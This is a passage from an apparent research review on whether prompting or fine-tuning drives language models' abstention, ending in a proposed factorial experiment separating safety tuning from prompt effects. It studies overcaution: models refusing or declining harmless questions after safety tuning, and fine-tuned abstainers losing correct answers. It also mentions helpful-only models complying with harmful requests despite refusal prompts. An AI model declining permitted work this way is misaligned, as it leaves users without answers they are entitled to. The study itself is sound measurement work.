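| Model | No target | Target 50% | Target 90% | No target, with the "I abstain" line | Target 50%, with the line | Target 90%, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
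| Tülu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

The "I abstain" line greatly changed how often models abstained, but the target percentage had almost no effect. Raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, yet the average fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A ceiling can't fully explain this, because models like Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room to abstain more and rose by only about three points.

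Other changes of wording had much larger effects. At a target of 75%, the average abstention rate was 20% under the original wording and ranged from 10% to 35% when Moon rephrased the rule. A prompt that simply gave permission to abstain, without any target, produced 55%. (Without the "I abstain" line, several of the models rarely declared an abstention. The grader inferred it from replies that gave no usable answer.)

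*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that abstention depended on the prompt's wording. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o told the model to answer a multiple-choice question only if its confidence was above a given target, and otherwise to ask for expert advice. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every target below 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a target of 100%. An experimenter who tried only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma couldn't abstain.

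The leading commercial models respond better. Moon notes that the four Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains would.

A model could fail to follow a target because it has no accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right or because it doesn't apply the rule. To separate these causes, Moon gave each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer under a 50% target and abstain under a 90% target. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. For Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, the test didn't fully separate the two causes, because their decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer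 as on the stated probability. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 used the target in this exercise, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31, but hardly used it when deciding whether to answer real questions.

### Whether prompts improve discrimination

A prompt can't add to what a model has learned, but it might change how well the model picks the questions to decline. Moon's results allow a rough check. When a prompt told the 12 versions never to abstain, they got about 47% of the questions right, a figure calculated from Moon's score for perfect selection. With the "I abstain" line and a 50% target, they answered only 7% of the questions but got 82% of those right.

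It isn't clear that the prompt made the models any better at judging their answers. Moon also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to "yes", known as P(True). Selecting the same number of answers by highest P(True) gave about the same accuracy as the "I abstain" line. The line most likely made the models require much more confidence before answering, but left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same.

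However, the threshold was far too high for a 50% target. The models could get 47 of every hundred questions right, but they answered only about six of those correctly. Moon got a much better result by applying the target outside the model, rescaling P(True) to match accuracy and then giving only the answers that scored above the target. At a 50% target, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, or about 33 right answers per hundred questions. It answered 17% of the questions at a 75% target and 4% at a 90% target.

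The models evidently had information that could support a sensible threshold, but the instruction didn't get them to use it. The outside method also has a weakness, because Moon rescaled P(True) using graded answers to the same set of questions. When the rescaling came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, the method did worse at a 75% target than abstaining on every question.

Without the "I abstain" line, the models' decisions were less consistent. A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at one target and answer it at a higher one. On average, a version did this on 13.5% of its questions, and one version did it on 40%. A shifted threshold doesn't account for these reversals. Some could be noise, or the stated target could itself have changed how sure the model was.

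Prompts can improve discrimination when they contain useful information and not just instructions. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The March 2025 version of the game's wiki contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features that the wiki documented only later. The study counted an abstention as correct only if the model admitted it lacked the information, not if it claimed the new feature didn't exist.

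Adding five wiki passages to the prompt raised the average share of correct abstentions from 17.1% to 56.4%. It also raised the share of answerable questions the models attempted, from 90.6% to 97.3%. The passages helped the models distinguish answerable questions from those they should decline, since a change in the threshold for answering alone would have raised one share and lowered the other. The passages helped even though those for the 300 newer questions never contained the answer.

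### Fine-tuning for abstention

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. All three abstained far more on the unanswerable questions than the models they came from, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. This put them on or near the best trade-off among the other 40 configurations tested. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the models along this trade-off but did not improve it.

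The 40 configurations differ in the model and in whether it writes out its reasoning first, but they all got the same instructions, so they don't compare training with prompting. The evidence on prompts comes from one of the fine-tuned models, Abstain-R1 3B, which has its own prompt. The model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, abstained correctly on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions under the standard prompt and 75.7% under Abstain-R1's prompt, where it attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions. The trained Abstain-R1 abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones.

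The prompt therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 points, and someone who compared only the two released models under their usual prompts would have credited all 52 to training. Training raised correct abstention by 12 points, while attempts fell by less than three points, a drop that could be chance with 700 questions. Training therefore seems to have made the model modestly better at recognising which questions it would get wrong, and not only more reluctant to answer.

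The other two fine-tuned models, called Trust-Align, lost many more correct answers by being cautious. The 3B version abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It got 52.2% of its attempts right, against 50.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from, so it lost about as many correct answers as it would have by declining at random. It was trained to answer only from supplied documents, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

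A prompt with the same rule had a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues told nine configurations to answer only from a supplied passage. The configurations declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% of the answerable ones under the standard prompt. Many of the extra abstentions followed the instruction correctly, since the passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

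### Turning a prompt into training

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the closest comparison between a prompt and training, because Li and Gu trained a prompt's effect into the weights. They used Qwen3 reasoning models and problems missing a piece of information. Their two-sentence prompt told the model to answer if the question could be answered from the information given, and otherwise to abstain.

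The method uses two copies of a model. One gets the prompt and stays fixed, while the other attempts a problem without the prompt. At each token of the attempt, training nudges the unprompted copy's probabilities toward those the prompted copy would give after the same text. Li and Gu did this for only ten updates, with 32 attempts per update, on a single problem. The problem was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call if the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, but the starting price was left out.

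They tested the models on 340 solvable problems and 404 unanswerable ones in math, history and graduate-level science. Each cell gives the results for the original model, the original model with an abstention prompt, and the trained model without the prompt.

| Model | Solvable problems right | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Abstained on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7% / 82.6% / 83.8% | 53.5% / 69.6% / 64.1% | 0.3% / 0.6% / 0.3% |
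| Qwen3-4B | 90.6% / 90.3% / 87.1% | 47.0% / 74.8% / 86.1% | 0.0% / 0.6% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% / 90.0% / 89.1% | 47.8% / 78.7% / 85.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 2.6% |

Training made the two larger models abstain more than the prompt it imitated did, but it also lost them a few right answers. It made the smallest model abstain less than the prompt did. Li and Gu report that longer training made the models abstain more on hard science questions, where not knowing a fact resembles missing a premise. So training a model to abstain on one kind of question can make it abstain on another.

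A control experiment repeated the ten updates on the same payphone problem with the starting price put back. The 4B model then abstained on only 45.8% of unanswerable problems, about the same as the original model. The missing information, not fine-tuning in general, caused the change.

The training seems to have changed how the model responded to missing information, but not whether it detected it. The original 4B model noted the missing information in its reasoning on 316 of the 404 unanswerable problems, then answered anyway in 42.7% of those cases. After training, that figure was 4.5%. A probe trained on the original model's activations separated solvable from unanswerable problems about as well after training (AUROC 0.955) as before (0.957).

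Li and Gu also checked for overlap with safety refusal. They computed the *gradient* for each behavior, which is the direction in weight space that training would follow on its first step. The payphone problem's gradient had a cosine of 0.81 with that of other unanswerable problems and −0.03 with that of safety refusal. This matters for the opposite question too, because the overlap is symmetric. If a small training step of size η follows the safety gradient, the abstention loss changes by approximately

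$$\Delta L_{\text{abstain}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{abstain}} \cdot g_{\text{safety}}$$

The two gradients are almost at right angles, so the first small step of safety training should barely change this kind of abstention, which is evidence against spillover.

The evidence covers only that first step in one 4-billion-parameter model. It also covers only missing premises, not missing knowledge. Son and colleagues went through their safety data three times, and the gradients change over that many steps. In the behavioral check, refusals of harmful requests rose from 60 of 64 (93.8%) to 63 (98.4%), and the model refused none of 64 harmless requests before or after training. Li and Gu conclude that abstention training left safety intact, which seems right, but a test this small could miss a slight increase in refusals.

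### How a prompt differs from safety tuning

Prompts differ most clearly from training in how long their effects last. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when a new conversation starts without it. The effect of training can last without any instruction, as Li and Gu measured directly. But how far trained abstention carries over depends on what the training rewarded. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer prompts with a confidence target only if its rescaled P(True) exceeded the target, and to always answer prompts without one. Abstention under ordinary prompts didn't rise at all.

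The measurements don't show that training depends less on wording than prompting does. At a target of 75%, Moon's fine-tuned model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. The model also didn't learn to treat the target as a scale. It answered 31% of questions at a 50% target, which it had seen in training, and only 17% at a more lenient 30% target, which it hadn't. A version trained on four targets answered less as the target rose, but the same added line undid its tendency to decline too. Nobody has checked whether Son and colleagues' safety-tuned models would still decline more often if the prompt asked for a brief reply.

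Prompts that conflict with a model's training have had mixed results. One line about scoring nearly eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions, so a prompt can override caution learned in training. Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt, by contrast, made reasoning models abstain more. Yet most of the helpful-only models that Khursheed and colleagues tested kept complying with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse. Whether a prompt overrides training probably depends on how strongly training rewarded the behaviour, but no one has measured the effect of varying that reward.

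A model can also read a prompt and reason about it, while a change to the weights leaves no text to read, so models might explain prompted abstentions better than trained ones. The nearest test is Ling and colleagues' follow-up question about why a model had chosen "Unknown", but it doesn't settle the matter. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models chose the explanation that the problem was unanswerable. The only other choice was that the problem had been too hard for them, so they couldn't report that the extra option had influenced them.

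The prompts in these experiments differ from safety tuning mainly in subject matter. They deal openly with abstaining, guessing or confidence, while safety tuning deals with harmful requests and would have to affect trivia answers indirectly. None of these studies tested the closest equivalent, which would be a system prompt that only tells a model to refuse dangerous requests, followed by harmless trivia questions.

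A model's training also determines how strongly it reacts to a prompt. With no confidence target, adding Moon's "I abstain" line to the prompt raised abstention from 1% to 81% in OLMo 2 7B but only from 2% to 23% in Tülu 3 8B, although the two models had nearly the same post-training recipe. Under the plain prompt alone, they would have looked almost equally willing to answer. A comparison between a safety-tuned model and its untuned version could mislead in the same way if it used only one prompt.

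## Experiments that would separate training from prompting

An experiment with a *factorial design* could answer most of what the existing studies leave open. Researchers would train copies of one model on different data, then test every copy on the same questions under each of several prompts. They could then measure the separate effects of training and prompting, and whether training changes how the model reacts to a prompt.

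No one appears to have run this experiment on safety tuning and abstention. The plan below is a proposal, though most of its parts have a published precedent. Its sample sizes and calculations are suggestions unless they come from a named study.

The nearest one varied only the prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, crossed eight kinds of system prompt with three levels of detail on 13 models. They wanted to know whether prompts make models better at telling harmful requests from safe ones or only more willing to refuse. They measured discrimination with *d′*, and willingness with the *criterion*:

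$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

Here *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* is the share of safe requests refused, and *z* again converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A lower *c* means the model is more willing to refuse. On average, *c* was 0.55 under prompts that favored answering and 0.30 under prompts that favored refusing, and it was lower under the latter in all 13 models. Discrimination changed less. The reliable differences in *d′* were about 0.2, and their direction varied between models.

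*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same split to successive releases of AI agents. DeepSeek's newer model had almost the same *d′* as its predecessor (1.32 against 1.27) but was clearly more willing to act. Neither study can isolate the effect of safety data, because the models and releases they compare also differ in many other ways.

### One model, three kinds of training

The starting model should follow instructions well but have had little safety tuning. Tülu 3 8B without its safety data is a good candidate, since anyone can retrain it from the Allen Institute's public data and code. Researchers would then compare three kinds of copy:

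- The *safety copy* gets 2,000 safety examples mixed into 18,000 ordinary instructions.
- The *harmless copy* gets the same 18,000 instructions, with 2,000 harmless examples in place of the safety ones.
- The *untouched copy* gets no further training.

The difference between the untouched and harmless copies is the effect of further training in general, and the difference between the harmless and safety copies is the effect of the safety examples. Son and colleagues' experiment had no control like the harmless copy.

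The harmless examples have to match the safety examples in length, tone and opening words. Kim and Kim found that a fixed opening with no safety language still led to more needless refusals than answers that went straight to the reasons. Replacing their stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones helped, but not as much as dropping it. So if the safety answers all begin alike, the harmless answers should as well. The match can't be perfect, because examples that refuse train the model to decline and examples that answer don't. This difference doesn't need to be removed, because its effect is one of the things the experiment is meant to test.

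Using only one set of harmless examples may also mislead. The solvable payphone problem that Li and Gu used as a control hardly changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained on unanswerable questions, but training on two other solvable problems raised the rate from 47% to 50% for one and 61% for the other. Their method also trains in an abstention prompt, so the spread may be wider than ordinary training would give. Still, someone who had tried only the problem that gave 61% would have attributed a 14-point rise in abstention to solvable arithmetic. Testing two or three harmless sets would reveal such a fluke.

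Each kind of training needs at least five runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other random details. Runs with the same seed should present the shared instructions in the same order. With one harmless set, this gives ten trained models plus the untouched one.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Wen and colleagues describe work in which updating all the weights on abstention data led to needless refusals and forgetting. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced both problems. Large developers usually update all the weights, so the main runs should too, but repeating a few with LoRA would show whether any spillover depends on how much the training changes the model.

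### Questions and prompts

The experiment needs three sets of harmless questions, about 4,000 in all:

- 2,000 are ordinary factual questions, chosen so that the starting model gets about half of them right when it has to answer.
- 1,000 form 500 pairs, in which one question is answerable and its partner lacks a detail or asks about something invented.
- 1,000 are harmless factual questions on sensitive topics, such as which poison a famous murderer used. Each should have a partner among the ordinary questions that the starting model finds about equally hard.

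Testing both copies on a few hundred plainly harmful requests would show whether the safety training worked. If the safety copy doesn't refuse more of these than the harmless copy, it can't be used to measure spillover.

Every copy gets every question under six prompts: a neutral one, "answer anyway", "decline if unsure", and confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The targets can use the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which the prompt includes the penalty for a mistake. It is also worth adding a seventh prompt, still untested, that only tells the model to refuse dangerous requests.

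The best neutral prompt is no system prompt at all. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biology questions, includes a condition that omits the system prompt field from the request instead of leaving it empty. Some chat templates insert default text when there is no system prompt, so the researchers should also check what the model receives.

Each prompt needs at least three wordings, the number Gupta and Tanwisuth used, because a single wording can fail completely, as happened with Gemma 3 27B. With seven prompts, three wordings, 4,000 questions and 11 models, the experiment needs 924,000 replies. This should be manageable, since most replies are short and Gupta and Tanwisuth collected over 2.4 million.

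The confidence targets probably won't change the answer rate much. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base, and only the paper's own method made the model respond clearly to a target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model trained this way abstained more often, from about 19% to 49% of the time, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. An earlier method also used varying targets in training, but its results hardly changed with the target.

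The reason is that the training algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If the replies earn only two different rewards, the division cancels out the size of the gap between them. A wrong answer then counts the same in training whether the prompt set the penalty at one point or nine. When He and colleagues removed the division, the model learned to distinguish the targets.

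In the main experiment, the targets therefore mostly test whether safety tuning changes how well a model follows a stated threshold, while the plainer prompts change the answer rate. A second version could start from a model trained with He and colleagues' method. On competition math, their model responded to targets set one percentage point apart, which would let researchers adjust the answer rate very finely.

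### Labeling the replies

Experimenters should label each reply as an answer, an abstention, a safety refusal, an unclear refusal such as "I can't help with that", a clarifying question, or no usable reply. A single "refused" label would combine abstentions with safety refusals, which the experiments need to tell apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that standard evaluations often count clarifying questions as refusals, although the two behaviors are very different.

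Their judging procedure is worth copying. The judge was given only the reply, so the prompt's instructions couldn't bias its labels. It labeled each reply three times under differently worded instructions, and a panel of judges settled disagreements. A separate judge, given the question and the reference answer, can then mark the answers right or wrong. Neither judge should be one of the models in the experiment.

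Two rules about missing data are easy to overlook. Lim and colleagues kept garbled replies in the total when they calculated abstention rates, so that a damaged model wouldn't look better because its worst replies had been dropped. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) kept its two conditions comparable by leaving a request out of both sides of the paired comparison when the judge gave no verdict on one of the replies.

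Zahraei and colleagues found that automatic judges can mistake answers for refusals, so people should also read a few hundred replies labeled as refusals from each kind of copy. They should count the unclear refusals first as abstentions and then as safety refusals. If the conclusion changes, the labels aren't good enough to support it.

### Measuring confidence without letting the model decline

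The analysis requires a measure of the model's confidence in each answer, including the answers it withheld. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* has the closest published method. It first gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers and no way to abstain, and took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. It corrected the calibration with a temperature fitted on another 1,000 questions. It then gave the models the original questions again with abstention allowed.

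Multiple choice suits this step because it keeps models from refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the same questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in open-ended form and with four lettered options. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, even among those that Llama had refused more than half the time in open-ended form. They also picked the right letter about as often on the questions they had refused as on the others, so they had the knowledge to answer them.

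The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of the drop in refusals. It seems to make Llama settle on an answer before a refusal can develop. Activations for the questions Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the refusal direction in the open-ended format, but less than 0.04 in the lettered format, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Switching off ten attention heads that promote answer letters raised the probability of the word that usually begins a refusal from under 1% to about 5%.

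Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge and confidence well, but they are very bad at measuring how often a model declines to answer. A safety-tuned model could refuse half of all open-ended questions about poisons and show no sign of it on a multiple-choice test. These tests probably hide "I don't know" in the same way, because the model can only answer with a single letter. Answer rates therefore have to come from open-ended questions. Adding "Unknown" as an option wouldn't fix this, because Ling and colleagues found that such an option could greatly increase abstention by itself.

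Recognizing an answer in a list is easier than recalling it, so the experiment should include a second measure of confidence. It could use the method from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which asks a model about each of four options in turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Every copy would then rate the same candidate answers. If the rating is a yes or no, half of the questions should ask whether the answer is wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used reversed questions like these to show that apparent caution in several models was mostly a preference for the word "No".

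For the main analysis, each question's confidence score should come from the untouched copy and stay the same for every other copy, because scores from different versions of a model may not be comparable. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told six base models and their post-trained versions how common AI-written texts were in a set. The base models shifted their answers less than that information warranted, and most of the post-trained ones shifted too much. The same score may therefore lead to different behavior before and after training. A fixed score avoids this problem, but it may fit retrained copies slightly worse, because training can change what a model knows. That is another reason to compare the safety copy with the harmless copy, for which the fixed score should be about equally out of date.

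### The regression

The basic model is a logistic regression:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{answer}) = a + b\,C$$

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and *C* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The *intercept* *a* sets the model's overall willingness to answer, and the *slope* *b* sets how strongly its decision depends on confidence. The model's answering threshold is the confidence at which it answers half the time, *C* = −*a*/*b*.

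In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o had a slope *b* of about 5 and a threshold of about 77%, which makes *a* about −3.85. With these values, the model answers 66% of the questions on which it is 90% confident, 21% of those at 50%, and 5% of those at 20%. Lowering *a* by 1 would reduce these shares to 41%, 9% and 2%, and raise the threshold to 97%. If *b* fell to zero, GPT-4o would answer the same share of questions at every level of confidence.

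When the prompt allowed GPT-4o to abstain and told it to be "safe" rather than "sorry", the model declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. The prompt had made it much more reluctant to answer but only a little better at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

The full model lets training and prompting change both numbers:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{answer}) = (a_0 + a_1 S + a_2 D + a_3 SD) + (b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 D + b_3 SD)\,C$$

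*S* is 1 for the safety copy and 0 for the harmless copy. *D* is 1 under "decline if unsure" and 0 under the neutral prompt. The other prompts get terms of the same kind. The statistical model should also account for differences in answer rate between questions and between training runs.

If $a_1$ is negative and $b_1$ is zero, safety tuning has made the model less willing to answer without changing how much that willingness depends on its confidence. If $b_1$ is negative, the model has become worse at choosing which questions to decline. The terms $a_2$ and $b_2$ measure the same effects for the prompt, so the effects of training and prompting can be compared on the same scale.

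The interaction terms, $a_3$ and $b_3$, show whether the effect of safety tuning depends on the prompt. Equal effects on the logit scale can look unequal in percentages. Suppose safety tuning lowers the answer rate from 80% to 60% under the neutral prompt, and the harmless copy answers 98% of questions under "answer anyway". With no interaction, the safety copy would answer 95% under that prompt, so the same change in log-odds would appear as a drop of three points instead of 20. If the safety copy also answers 98%, there is an interaction. That would mean safety tuning changed the model's default behavior, and that one line in the prompt can undo the change.

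Dong and colleagues fitted a similar curve to 44 open models. Their questions asked whether a tool would help, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and a fixed rule calculated how strong the case for using it was. They ran into a problem that could easily recur here. In nine of the 21 models with the best-determined thresholds, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so the threshold was a feature of the fitted curve and not of the data. A model that declines at random would cause the same trouble, because it leaves some questions unanswered even when it is certain. It is therefore sensible to plot the raw answer rate at each confidence level first, and to fit a version with a ceiling:

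$$P(\text{answer}) = (1 - r)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bC)}}$$

Here *r* is the share of questions the model declines regardless of its confidence. Without this term, these refusals would lower the slope and look like poor judgment about confidence.

### Comparing copies at the same answer rate

The decisive comparison uses prompts to bring two copies of the model to the same answer rate, then compares their accuracy on the questions they answer. Unlike the regression, it doesn't depend on a confidence score that may be flawed.

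In the 100-question example, suppose the harmless copy answers all 100 questions under the neutral prompt and gets 57 right, while the safety copy answers only 70. A "decline if unsure" prompt then brings the harmless copy down to 70 answers as well. If the harmless copy declines the hardest questions, it gets 51 right, or 73%. The safety copy should match that if its threshold has moved, but should get only about 40 right, or 57%, if it declines indiscriminately.

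Prompts won't produce an answer rate of exactly 70%, but researchers can combine two prompts with rates on either side of it. If one wording gives an answer rate of 60% and another gives 85%, they can use the first wording's replies for a random 60% of the questions and the second's for the other 40%. The combined answer rate is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 85% = 70%. Averaging accuracy over many random splits gives a stable figure.

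Comparing the copies at every answer rate the prompts can reach is better still. The results can be plotted on the chart that He and colleagues use, which shows the error rate among answered questions against the share answered. This chart is standard in *selective prediction*, the study of models that may decline to answer. If safety tuning only moves the threshold, the safety copy and the harmless copy lie at different points on the same curve. If it makes the model worse at choosing which questions to decline, the safety copy's curve is higher.

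The prompt might make a model decline the wrong questions, so the comparison needs two reference points. One is the accuracy expected from random declining, which equals the copy's accuracy when it answers everything. The other is the accuracy from keeping the 70% of questions with the highest confidence scores. If the prompted harmless copy also gets only 57%, the prompt is no more selective than chance, and a tie between the two copies would not be evidence in favor of safety tuning.

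The table gives the predictions for the safety copy. The harmless copy gets 57 questions right when it answers all 100 and is 73% accurate when it answers 70.

| What safety tuning did | Intercept and slope | Right when answering all 100 | Accuracy at 70 answers | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both unchanged | 57 | 73% | The copies match under every prompt |
| Raised the threshold | *a* falls | 57 | 73% | The extra declines are "I don't know" on hard questions |
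| Caused indiscriminate declining | *r* rises | 57 | 57% | Easy and hard questions lose the same share of answers |
| Worsened discrimination | *b* falls | 57 | About 66% | AUROC falls even when both copies answer everything |
| Lowered confidence | *a* falls | 57 | 73% | The copy's own confidence scores fall below its accuracy |
| Erased knowledge | *b* may fall | 49 | 61% | Scores fall on the lettered test too |
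| Spread to sensitive topics | *a* falls on those topics only | 57 | 73% on ordinary facts | The extra declines are safety refusals |
| Changed only the default | *a* falls under the neutral prompt only | 57 | 73% | "Answer anyway" removes the difference |

Lost knowledge gives 61% at 70 answers, between the results for indiscriminate declining and worse discrimination. A researcher using only the matched comparison could easily confuse the three. Requiring both copies to answer every question separates lost knowledge from the other two. He et al. use the same check, which they call forced accuracy, to see whether training a model to abstain has reduced its ability. The instruction "Answer anyway" may not stop every refusal, so the lettered test is a useful backup.

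A raised threshold and lowered confidence differ only in the last column. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether each copy's confidence scores have moved away from its accuracy, despite the doubts about comparing those scores. If more than one harmless set gives the same answer, the result is probably reliable.

### How many questions and how many runs

Testing every copy on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the safety copy and the harmless copy act differently, one answering and the other declining, on 10% of the 2,000 ordinary questions. Score a question +1 if only the safety copy declined, −1 if only the harmless copy did, and 0 if they did the same. The average score *d* is the difference between their decline rates. If *q* is the share of questions on which they differ and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error is

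$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2000}} \approx 0.007$$

when *d* is small. That is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 1.4 points either way. If the copies had answered separate sets of 2,000 questions, each with an answer rate of 70%, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. It would take about 8,400 questions per copy to get it down to 0.7.

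For example, suppose the safety copy alone declined 130 questions and the harmless copy alone declined 70. The safety copy then declined three percentage points more of the questions, a difference of over four standard errors. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* uses another statistic for such pairs, the logarithm of (130 + 0.5)/(70 + 0.5), or 0.62. It would be about zero if the changes were equally common in both directions.

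The matched comparison is less precise because it uses only the answered questions. With 1,400 answers from each copy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is a little under two points, which is small enough to easily distinguish 73% from either 57% or 66%. But real effects may be far smaller than those in the invented example.

None of this covers chance in training, and more questions wouldn't help with that. If runs that differ only in their seed have decline rates with a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

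$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

for *k* runs of each kind. That is 1.6 points with three runs, 1.3 with five and 0.9 with ten. The two-point figure is a guess, which a pilot with three runs on each dataset would replace with an estimate.

Five runs of each kind would easily confirm an effect as large as the 15 to 30 points in Son and colleagues' TriviaQA results. But failing to find a difference wouldn't show that there is none. Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, perhaps three points, and claim "no effect" only if the whole 90% interval lies within three points of zero. With five runs, that interval extends about 2.4 points either way, so the measured difference would have to be 0.6 points or less. With ten runs, it could be up to 1.4 points.

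Dong and colleagues used this kind of test, with three seeds per condition, to check that moving a model's threshold had not changed its discrimination. They confirmed this for two of their four models, but the results for the other two were inconclusive. Three seeds are probably too few for a study whose most likely result may be little or no effect.

### Checks before the main run

Mistakes in running the models could create a false effect. Fafuła's faulty run showed that a different chat template can change a model's output, so the researchers should compare the exact tokens that each copy receives. They should also set a generous limit on reply length and count the replies that reach it, in case the safety copy has picked up a wordy style like FalseReject's.

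A pilot should confirm that the prompts work. On the untouched copy, "answer anyway" should bring the answer rate close to 100%, and "decline if unsure" should bring it well below the neutral rate. A model that almost never declines under any prompt can't be used in a matched comparison. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

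Experimenters should also fix the prompts, labels and main comparisons before seeing the results. With seven prompts, three question sets and several measures of confidence, some difference between the copies will almost certainly look significant by chance. The first comparison should be how often the safety and harmless copies decline to answer questions about ordinary facts under the neutral prompt, and the second should be their accuracy at the same answer rate.

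### Training a prompt into the weights

A follow-up could remove the difference in subject matter between the safety examples and the prompts about uncertainty. Researchers would train a fourth kind of copy to behave without the "decline if unsure" prompt the way the untouched copy behaves with it. Li and Gu did this for questions with missing premises, and extending it to ordinary facts would only require different questions. Any remaining difference between the trained copy and the prompted one would come from whether the instruction is in the weights or in the prompt.

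This copy would also test the analysis. Because researchers would have moved its threshold on purpose, the regression should show a change in *a* and little change in *b*. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its results for the safety copy.

Dong and colleagues have shown that such a model is possible. They added a direction to a model's activations that made it more willing to say that a tool would help, then trained an unaltered copy to give the same answers. The threshold moved in all four models they tried, though the shift in one narrowly missed statistical significance, and the slope didn't change significantly in any run. A random direction of the same size moved the threshold at most a fifth as far. The shift also carried over to six other benchmarks. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had been too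 willing.

Training on correct answers, by contrast, both moved the threshold and made the slope much steeper. So the type of training determines whether one or both change, and there is no way to guess which type safety tuning resembles.

The main practical difficulty is that training can change a model's answer rate more than the prompt does, as it did in Li and Gu's two larger models. Their smallest model did best after four of ten updates, when 80% of its replies were correct (counting proper abstentions), and fell to 73% by the end. Saving a copy after every update would let researchers pick the one whose answer rate matches the prompted model's. They could then add "answer anyway" to both and see which stops abstaining more easily.

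### Varying the dose

If safety examples cause extra abstention, adding more of them should usually increase it. A second follow-up would train copies of the model on 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 safety examples, with harmless examples bringing each total to 20,000. A steady rise in abstention across these copies would be much harder to explain by chance than a single difference between two copies.

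The doses should span a wide range because the effect may not be proportional to the dose. In the work that Wen and colleagues summarize, a small number of safety instructions made replies safer without reducing general ability, and overcaution appeared only when there were too many. An experiment limited to small doses would have missed the overcaution.

Researchers should vary the style of the answers as well as the dose. They could compare stock refusals, refusals that only give reasons, and safe completions that help as far as they can. Kim and Kim's results suggest that stock refusals would spread furthest, since a fixed opening is easy to learn and to repeat in the wrong place. If stock refusals raised abstention on trivia and the other two did not, the wording of the answers would be the cause, rather than the lesson about harm. Developers could then avoid most of the extra abstention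 by rewriting the answers.

At each dose of safety examples, the researchers should also record how many harmful requests the model refuses. This would show how many fewer trivia questions the model answers for each gain in safety, and whether that drop begins only after further safety examples have stopped making the model safer.
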